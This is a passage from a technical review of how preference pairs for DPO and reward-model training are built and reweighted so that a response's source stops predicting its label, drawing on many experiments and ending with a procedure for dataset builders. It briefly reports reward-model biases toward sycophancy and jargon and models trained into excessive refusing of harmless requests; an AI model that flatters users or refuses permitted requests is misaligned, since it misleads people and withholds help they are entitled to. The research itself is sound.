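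| Policy chosen over another model | Source | – | – | −6.0 | −3.9 / 0.0 |
| Another model chosen over policy | Source | – | – | −13.5 | +0.6 / −0.3 |
| Two other sources | Source | +0.7 | – | – | −5.4 / +2.1 |

Huang and Goyal's results suggest that off-policy text makes training much less effective. The Llama 2 model gained at least 6.5 points more from its own responses than from those of Gemma or Mistral alone, though a wider reward margin in its own pairs may account for part of the difference. Mixing Gemma and Mistral responses did no further harm once each model supplied five candidates per prompt (a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 1.5 when each supplied one).

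Sun, Li and colleagues found almost no such loss for Zephyr. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's better answers may have hidden it, because Llama started with an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 24.6 per cent and Zephyr with 8.1. After Zephyr had trained on the UltraFeedback pairs, a second round with its own responses raised its length-adjusted win rate by 12.5 points, and one with Llama's responses raised it by 8.6. But without the length adjustment, both versions won 37 per cent of comparisons.

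One proposal divides alignment into two stages. A model that writes poor answers first needs varied responses from other sources, and only later benefits most from its own. To identify the stage, a preference model compares the policy's responses with the off-policy ones, and the set that wins more often is used for training. This rule selects the better text, which is consistent with the finding that the quality of chosen responses matters most. It failed in one case, when Zephyr's own responses won after a round of on-policy training but training on the UltraFeedback pairs then improved the model more.

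Training on on-policy responses can also make a model worse. The win rate of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, fell from 5.8 to 4.2 per cent after it was trained on its own responses, but held steady with the UltraFeedback pairs. Yan and colleagues' larger model improved after training on pairs in which neither response was its own.

In He and colleagues' judged results, pairs with one response from the policy did better than pairs with two or none, which suggests that mixing sources does no harm by itself. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which draws on-policy and off-policy responses with equal probability, also reports a benefit from combining them.

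The Tülu 3 model scored much lower when the source of a response always predicted its label. Its average over three benchmarks was 16.9 before training and 29.4 after training on the judged mixture, but 23.4 when its own response was always the chosen one and 15.9 when its own was always the rejected one. Wrong labels can't explain these drops, because the chosen responses had high scores and the rejected ones had low scores. This is the design from the case-control analysis in which good answers from one source are paired with bad answers from another, so training still rewards the source's style even though the labels are accurate.

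The gap in scores may explain part of the decline. He and colleagues don't say that they matched the gap in the two one-sided sets, and they found elsewhere that large gaps gave results about 5 points worse than moderate ones. That difference could explain most of the 6-point drop but not the 13.5-point one.

A shortcut alone can't easily explain why one direction was so much worse, since the two sources are equally easy to tell apart in both directions. He et al. suggest that DPO suppressed the policy's own outputs. This fits the third row of the logit calculation, where most of the lost probability goes to texts in neither column.

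Yet *What Matters in Data for DPO?* improved the same Tülu 3 model by keeping the chosen responses fixed and having the model generate all the rejected responses anew throughout training. The model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 12.7 to 37.6 per cent, close to the 35.8 per cent from fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, and its scores on the other benchmarks changed little or improved.

The paper explains why the two methods give similar results. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. If $\beta$ is small, all pairs start with nearly the same weight, so the downward push on fresh samples averages out to about zero and only the push towards the chosen responses remains. With a fixed set of low-scoring responses, as in He and colleagues' experiment, the downward push no longer cancels. This may be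 why one experiment failed and the other succeeded, though they also used different chosen responses and benchmarks.

### Refusals from people and from the model

In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, human-written refusals caused forgetting and excessive refusing, but the model's own refusals did not. Switching to the model's own refusals changed the source of the chosen responses from a person to the model, and also replaced text that the model found unlikely with text it could readily write. Both changes were incomplete because the model wrote its refusals under a special instruction. Each pair therefore still contrasted two sources in the sense used here, and the refusals may be less likely without the instruction.

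The comparison can still show that a perfect match between source and label need not cause these side effects, since the source decided the label in both versions. It can't show whether the off-policy responses' style or their low probability was responsible, and the report gives no figures for the size of either effect. It would be useful to add a version in which a single other model writes both the refusal and the ordinary answer. If forgetting returned, off-policy text would be the likelier cause.

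### A crossed experiment

Every column of the results table has gaps, and the columns are hard to compare because they involve different models, benchmarks and judges. An experiment with one policy, $P$, and two other models of similar ability, $A$ and $B$, could fill all the gaps. Each model would write several responses to every prompt, and a judge would score them without knowing which model wrote them. The researcher would then select pairs so that the chosen responses have the same score distribution in every dataset, and so do the rejected responses. The higher-scoring response in each pair would always be labeled as chosen, so the labels would be equally accurate in every dataset.

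The same-source datasets take both responses from $P$ or both from $A$. The mixed ones combine $P$ with $A$, or $A$ with $B$. Each mixture has an even version, in which each source supplies half of the chosen responses, and two one-sided versions, in which one source or the other supplies all of them. The harm from off-policy text is the difference in results between the $P$ pairs and the $A$ pairs. The harm from the shortcut is the difference between the even and one-sided versions of the same mixture. If the second difference is larger when $P$ is one of the two sources, the two problems make each other worse. Versions in which one source supplies 75 or 90 per cent of the chosen responses would show how quickly the harm from the shortcut grows.

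Benchmark scores alone would not identify the mechanism, so the researcher should also track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and train a classifier to recognise each model's writing. If the policy learns source style, its text should drift towards $A$ after training on pairs that always favour $A$, but not after training on pairs that favour each source equally often. If probability shifts to texts that are neither chosen nor rejected responses, both log-probabilities should fall, and the policy's text may come to resemble neither source.

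The experiment needs several benchmarks and repeated runs. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so at win rates near 20 per cent the difference between two models has a standard error of up to 2 points. That is larger than the 0.8-point difference between judged and source-labelled pairs in Huang and Goyal's Llama 2 results.

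## Ways to build or reweight pairs so that source and label come apart

Dataset builders can try to separate source from label before anyone runs the crossed experiment. Statisticians have four standard ways to deal with a nuisance factor: match on it, collect data in which it varies independently of the outcome, reweight the data, or include the factor in the model. Researchers have tried versions of all four on preference data, usually to remove the effect of one known feature such as length. All four are harder to apply to a source's style, which consists of many small features.

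### Revising one response to make the other

Two independent answers to a prompt differ in many ways unrelated to quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduces these differences by revising one response to produce the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible. The revision was labelled as chosen and Llama's original as rejected.

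They built three more datasets from the same prompts for comparison. The table shows how similar the two responses were on average. "Shared tokens" are those found in both responses, as a share of those found in either:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Label | Shared tokens | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision, Llama's original | Source | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two answers by Llama | Judge | 39% | 1,258 |
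| Two answers from UltraFeedback's pool | Judge | 18% | 1,203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, Llama's answer | Source | 24% | 1,607 |

Training on the revisions gave the best results of the four. The best model gained 7.65 points on the benchmark MixEval-Hard, which closed 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. That model also used a new variant of the DPO loss, which specifies whether the probability of each response should rise or fall, so the revisions may not account for the whole gain. The revisions worked better than answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the chosen text and Llama the rejected text in both datasets, so a stronger source can't explain the difference. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it to the closer contrast within each pair.

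A reviser leaves its own traces, though. In one published example, the task is to judge how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer includes the claim that two of them are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three. The revision also adds several unrequested remarks about the prominence of Paris and its fame as a culinary capital.

Such traces can affect a reward model more than their frequency suggests. Suppose Llama uses lists in 30 per cent of its answers, and the reviser adds a list to one in ten of the answers without one but removes only one list in thirty. Then only the chosen response has a list in 7 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected response has one in 1 per cent. Picking the response with a list, and guessing when both or neither has one, is right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the two independent sources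 in the earlier example. But the odds ratio is 7 instead of 3.5, so a reward model that detected only lists would add 1.95 to a response's score for a list instead of 1.25. The model may barely learn so rare a cue in a short training run, but it can learn it thoroughly if training continues for long enough.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) deal with the traces a rewriter leaves by comparing two rewrites instead of a rewrite and the original. To test whether reward models favour jargon, for example, they have a language model add jargon to an answer and then rewrite the result without it. Dataset builders could do something similar with training pairs by having the reviser reword the rejected response without correcting it. Both responses would then contain the reviser's habits of wording, though the rejected one might lack habits that appear only when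 the reviser tries to improve a text.

### Matching on length or reasoning

In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, Zhu (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to rewrite neutral Chinese sentences in the voice of fictional characters, writing out its reasoning before each sentence. Zhu generated the rejected responses by running the same model without its list of the character's typical words. This changed the reasoning as well as the sentence, so the policy could learn to tell chosen from rejected responses without writing better sentences. Zhu therefore used identical reasoning in both responses of each pair.

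Zhu solved this by putting the chosen response's reasoning before both final sentences. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The shared reasoning therefore adds the same amount to both responses and cancels in the DPO loss, so only the final sentences can affect training.

The test score measures how closely a sentence matches the character's style, and counts only sentences that keep their meaning. The score was 0.610 before DPO. Ordinary DPO ordered every training pair correctly by step 60 but left the score at 0.610, while DPO with shared reasoning raised it to 0.632. The gain is small for a test of 150 sentences, and ordinary DPO did better for one of the eight characters (0.549 against 0.510). The training curves are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the final scores.

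This method assumes that the reasoning isn't what makes the chosen response better. In maths, the reasoning often does make it better, so sharing it would be overmatching, because the policy could no longer learn from the pairs which reasoning to prefer. Zhu also dropped pairs whose responses differed too much in length, which risks the same problem when a good answer needs to be longer. Matching on length alone may also achieve little. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' safety experiments, it barely changed the attack success rate.

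### Adding pairs that go against the pattern

A feature stops predicting the label when it appears as often in rejected responses as in chosen ones. Dataset builders can reach this balance by adding pairs, and a small number may be enough. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every sample with a list from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on 200 pairs of texts that were identical except for the list, and it scored the version with the list higher 51 per cent of the time. They then added training pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. Adding 0.14 per cent more data this way raised the figure to 71.5 per cent, and adding 0.7 per cent raised it to 77.5. For bold text, adding 0.7 per cent raised it from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

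These pairs had such a strong effect partly because the two responses in each pair differed only in the list, and partly because the researchers had removed everything else in the data related to lists. The pairs would probably have less effect in a dataset where both chosen and rejected responses contained lists. But a reviser's stray habit meets the same conditions if it appears on one side of a few pairs and nowhere else.

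Bharadwaj and colleagues added preference pairs to remove biases toward five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They started with Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When neither response in a pair had a given feature, they used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to include it. They then fine-tuned reward models on these new pairs, along with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data varied.

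To measure the effect, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the models with human majority votes on 100 test pairs per feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. With so few test pairs, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the researchers also offer an explanation for the two increases. The original models chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so adding pairs in which these features always lose made the models choose such answers too rarely compared with people.

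Adding edited copies of pairs has two further limits when the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. In the earlier list example, of 1,000 source-labelled pairs, 420 have a list only in the chosen response, 120 have one only in the rejected response, and 280 have no list in either. Copying those 280 pairs and adding a list to each rejected response would raise the 120 to 400, making lists nearly neutral. But the strong source still writes every chosen response, including in the copies, so a reward model that recognises its vocabulary is still right every time. And if the rewriter edits only rejected responses, as GPT-4o did here, its traces become a sign of a bad answer.

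Resampling existing pairs needs no rewriter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, split their pairs by whether the chosen response is the longer one, and sample the two groups more evenly. If $f^+$ and $f^-$ are the original shares of the two groups, the new share of pairs with a longer chosen response is

$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}}$$

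With $\tau = 1$, a share of 60 per cent becomes 55. Values below about 0.5 make the imbalance worse, and $\tau = 0.1$ would turn 60 per cent into 88. This sampling also selects pairs by which response won. If a fair judge preferred the longer answer 60 per cent of the time for good reasons, resampling to an exactly even split would lower the longer answer's reward by about 0.41.

RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to keep a reward model from relying on features that are visible without the prompt. It adds pairs that include responses written for other prompts, labeling a relevant answer as better than an off-topic one and two off-topic answers as tied. In mixed-source data, this method could easily produce pairs in which the weak model's response is preferred, by matching its relevant answer with the strong model's answer to a different question. But a reward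 model mainly learns relevance from such pairs, and a builder usually wants to know which of two relevant answers is better.

### Training on ties

Ties, which are pairs of equally good responses labelled by a coin toss, come from an earlier 2026 paper, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. According to Moya and colleagues, that paper shows that a simple policy keeps relying on irrelevant features however much data it gets, for two reasons. The features predict the winner directly, and they also accompany real differences in quality, so the policy gives them some of the weight that quality should get. Ties remove the first cause because the label is random, and the second because the responses are equally good.

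Moya and colleagues show that some ties are more useful than others. Let $m$ be the difference between the implicit rewards that the policy gives to the two responses. Averaged over both outcomes of the coin toss, a tie pushes the policy towards equal rewards with a strength proportional to $\tanh(|m|/2)$. This push is zero when the rewards are already equal, 10 per cent of its maximum at $m = 0.2$, and 76 per cent at $m = 2$.

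A tie that reduces the policy's reliance on one irrelevant feature can even increase its reliance on another that accompanies the first, because the ordinary pairs still push the policy to fit their labels. Predicting which ties will help requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of the policy's reliance on such features, and both take a lot of computation to estimate. Keeping the ties with the largest $|m|$ takes less, since it requires only the log-probabilities of the texts. This rule is the best on average if the ties differ in the same kinds of ways as the training pairs. In the experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

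Nobody knows how to rewrite a response so that only its source changes, but judges rate some existing pairs as ties. If a dataset builder accepted GPT-4 Turbo's label reversals in orca_dpo_pairs and chose at random in each pair the model rated a tie, the weaker source would supply about 31 per cent of the chosen responses instead of none. However, these ties are weaker controls than pairs that differ only in source would be, because two responses can have different strengths that happen to balance.

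### Weights from an estimated source probability

Instead of adding pairs, a builder can count some of them more than others. Suppose a classifier looks only at the style of a text and estimates the probability $e(y)$ that the chosen source wrote it, given equal numbers of texts from both sources. The builder then multiplies the loss on each source-labelled pair by a weight based on its chosen response:

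$$w(y_c) = \frac{1 - e(y_c)}{e(y_c)}$$

In the earlier list example, a text with a list has $e = 0.67$ and a weight of 0.5, and a text without one has $e = 0.36$ and a weight of 1.75. Weighting lowers the share of chosen texts with lists from 60 to 30 per cent, matching the share among rejected texts, so lists no longer affect the reward. Manski and Lerman's weights depend only on the outcome, whereas these vary from text to text.

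The classifier's inputs must exclude anything that makes an answer good. If it used the whole text, the weights would make the chosen responses resemble the rejected ones in quality too, and the best-fitting reward would be the same for every answer.

Even with a pure measure of style, the weights become extreme as soon as the sources are easy to recognise. The table assumes that the sources differ in several independent features, each as common as the lists. The last column gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative as 10,000 weighted ones:

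| Features that differ | Largest weight | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 7,273 |
| 5 | 16 | 2,035 |
| 10 | 269 | 414 |
| 20 | about 73,000 | 17 |

With 20 features, the result depends almost entirely on the few chosen texts that could pass for the rejected source's work. Sun, Yin and colleagues' classifier could tell chat models apart almost without error, so real pairs of sources may be worse than the last row. Capping the weights would keep a few texts from dominating but leave part of the style difference in place.

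### Weights from measured effects on a benchmark

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted pairs without identifying the sources of the responses. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly different versions of it to estimate how giving each pair more weight would change the loss on parts of RM-Bench. On the easy part of this benchmark the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, and on the hard part the wrong answer is. They calculated the smallest change in weights that should raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, and trained a new model with those weights. About 5 per cent of the weights came out negative, so they swapped the labels of those pairs.

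The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. The third column covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game:

| Weights | Easy | Hard | Harmless requests, easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 42.4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
| Aimed at easy, normal and hard parts | 73.6 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 76.0 |
| Same, with refusal pairs reset to 1 | 76.7 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
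| Aimed at each part of five subjects | 82.0 | 52.6 | 94.6 | 73.1 |

The first set of weights raised accuracy on the hard part by 14.2 points and lowered it on the easy part by 14.0. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell from 70.6 to 69.1 per cent. So the new model relied less on style, as intended, but was no better at recognising correct answers.

The collapse on harmless requests shows a risk of any correction for length, because a helpful answer to such a request is much longer than a refusal. Wang, Donoway and Murfet found 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on the hard part. Weights based on length alone did far more damage. In a single run, they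 raised accuracy on the hard part to 72.0 per cent but lowered it to 46.3 per cent on the easy part and by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. Those weights were deliberately strong, and milder ones might have done better.

Nearly a third of the data came from Magpie Ultra, where an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones, so each response's source determined its label. The method tended to reduce the weight of these pairs, especially with the more detailed targets. The pairs improved the reward model overall, but they helped most where style and correctness agreed. In the published samples, some rejected responses contain leftover formatting codes from chat transcripts, which make their source obvious.

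The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, but the weights can be reused on related models. They raised accuracy on the hard part by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one, but only by 2.8 for a Llama model. Correcting for source instead of length would require a benchmark in which the weaker source often gives the right answer.

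### Terms that absorb length and format

Adjustment keeps the data unchanged and adds a separate term to the model for the nuisance variable. For length, the builder can add $\rho\,\Delta$ to the reward gap during training, where $\Delta$ is how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one, and omit the term when using the reward model. The term accounts for the effect of length on the labels, so the reward model doesn't have to learn that effect.

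The sign of the term matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues subtract $\rho\,\Delta$ from the reward gap inside the loss and then subtract it again from the fitted gap. A reward model that can measure length precisely learns a gap that is larger by $\rho\,\Delta$ to offset the first subtraction. The second subtraction then returns it to the gap of an ordinary reward model, so in theory the penalty has no effect at the optimum. It could still help in practice, because the corrected reward starts out penalising length and a short training run may not fully undo that.

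Zhang, Xiong and colleagues train a reward model with two outputs, one meant for quality and one for format, whose sum predicts the labels. An extra penalty discourages any correlation between the quality output and the number of lists or bold words, and encourages one for the format output. The aim is to keep only the quality output afterwards. The table compares this with deleting every pair that contains lists or bold text. The last two columns give accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after the removal of pairs that format alone might decide:

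| Method | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Delete pairs with bold or lists | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Both methods removed the bias, but deletion discarded 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model less accurate. The version with two outputs at first worked poorly for bold text, which appears in fewer than 2 per cent of responses. Many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable, so the researchers grouped the pairs and skipped the penalty for batches without bold text. The method also works only for features that a program can count, and it removes the reward for any merit that regularly accompanies the feature.

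### Why a source term fails when one source always wins

A builder could try to treat the source in the same way, using the constant $\gamma$ from the correction for filtered pairs. This constant is added to the reward gap between a text by source $A$ and one by source $B$. The builder would train the reward $r$ and $\gamma$ together, then discard $\gamma$, hoping that $r$ reflects only quality.

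If $A$ wrote every chosen response, this method fails completely. With $r$ set to zero for every text, the loss per pair is $\log(1+e^{-\gamma})$, which is 0.69 at $\gamma = 0$, 0.007 at $\gamma = 5$ and 0.00005 at $\gamma = 10$. The source term alone can therefore fit the labels arbitrarily well. Every pair pushes $\gamma$ in the same direction, so it can grow quickly. As it grows, the weight of each pair in training $r$ falls, from 50 per cent at the start to 0.7 per cent at $\gamma = 5$. Discarding $\gamma$ then leaves a reward that has learned almost nothing about quality.

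Some pairs must reverse the roles, so that $B$'s response wins. Once they do, $\gamma$ can't explain all the labels, and $r$ has to account for why $B$ won in those cases. For small differences in quality, the information that a pair provides about $r$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs that $A$ wins:

| Share of pairs that $B$ wins | Information per pair, relative to an even split | Pairs needed for the same precision |
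|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 × |
| 30% | 84% | 1.2 × |
| 10% | 36% | 2.8 × |
| 1% | 4% | 25 × |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Reversals, where the response from the usually rejected source is chosen, don't have to make up half the pairs. A judge comparing two unequal models may well produce enough of them, as in Huang and Goyal's judged pairs.

Making each source supply half of the chosen responses has a small drawback, which the source term can correct. Suppose raters call 70 per cent of $A$'s answers good and 50 per cent of $B$'s. A builder pairs good answers by $A$ with bad ones by $B$ in half the data, and does the reverse in the other half. Lists are now chosen as often as they are rejected, but the data no longer reflect that $A$'s answers are good more often. If the source can be identified from the text, the best-fitting reward for everything $A$ writes is too low by 0.85,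 the logarithm of the odds ratio between the two rates. Fixing $\gamma$ at −0.85 during training and removing it afterwards corrects this.

### What poor overlap costs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat overlap as a basic condition for learning preferences, borrowing it from the study of cause and effect. Every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. They tested partial failures of this condition with UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. A formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters decided every label, and the reward models saw only the texts. The researchers varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data:

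| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in test | Accuracy, negative correlation in test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

On an ordinary test, accuracy falls by less than 2 points from the first row to the last, so the problem is hardly visible. On the reversed test, which breaks the correlation, accuracy falls by nearly 7 points. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, close to that in the third row. The reversed test is somewhat harder even with no correlation in training, so only part of the gap in each row comes from poor overlap. Source style and quality could become entangled in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that, because both of its features are real merits.

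A second experiment used HH-RLHF prompts and two kinds of labeller, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. When there was no overlap, with each kind of labeller seeing only one kind of prompt, reward models were less than 55 per cent accurate at predicting how the labellers would judge the other kind. This included a model with an extra training objective designed to remove information about the prompt type. That model improved the most when the training data included some mismatched examples. A better training method can thus help when overlap is limited, but not when it is missing.

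### A procedure for dataset builders

1. **Start with one source if it is good enough.** Draw several responses per prompt from one model and pair a better one with a worse one, so that the model's habits appear on both sides. Add other sources if the model rarely writes good answers. Zephyr, for example, improved more on UltraFeedback's varied responses than on its own.
2. **Let a judge label mixed pairs, and hide the source names.** Huang and Goyal's Llama 2 model did better with judged labels than with source labels on the same texts. Keep the weaker source's wins, because deleting them brings back the bias of source labels.
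3. **Count how often the weaker source wins.** Below about 10 per cent, each pair says little about quality apart from source. Draw more candidates from the weaker source and enter its best ones, choosing them with a separate score before the judge compares the pair. Record any later filtering by winner, so that weights or a fixed source term can correct it.
4. **Measure how well style predicts the label, subject by subject.** Include rare features, since Zhang, Xiong and colleagues swayed a reward model with less than 1 per cent of added data.
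5. **Correct known features with a few ties or reversed pairs.** Pass both texts through the same rewriter. Add the pairs gradually and compare the result with human preferences, because Bharadwaj and colleagues overcorrected two of their five features.
6. **Test with the roles reversed.** Use pairs in which the weaker source is right, as well as pairs from a single source. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's ordinary test missed most of the damage. Also test prompts on which the suppressed feature is useful, such as harmless requests that call for a long answer instead of a short refusal.
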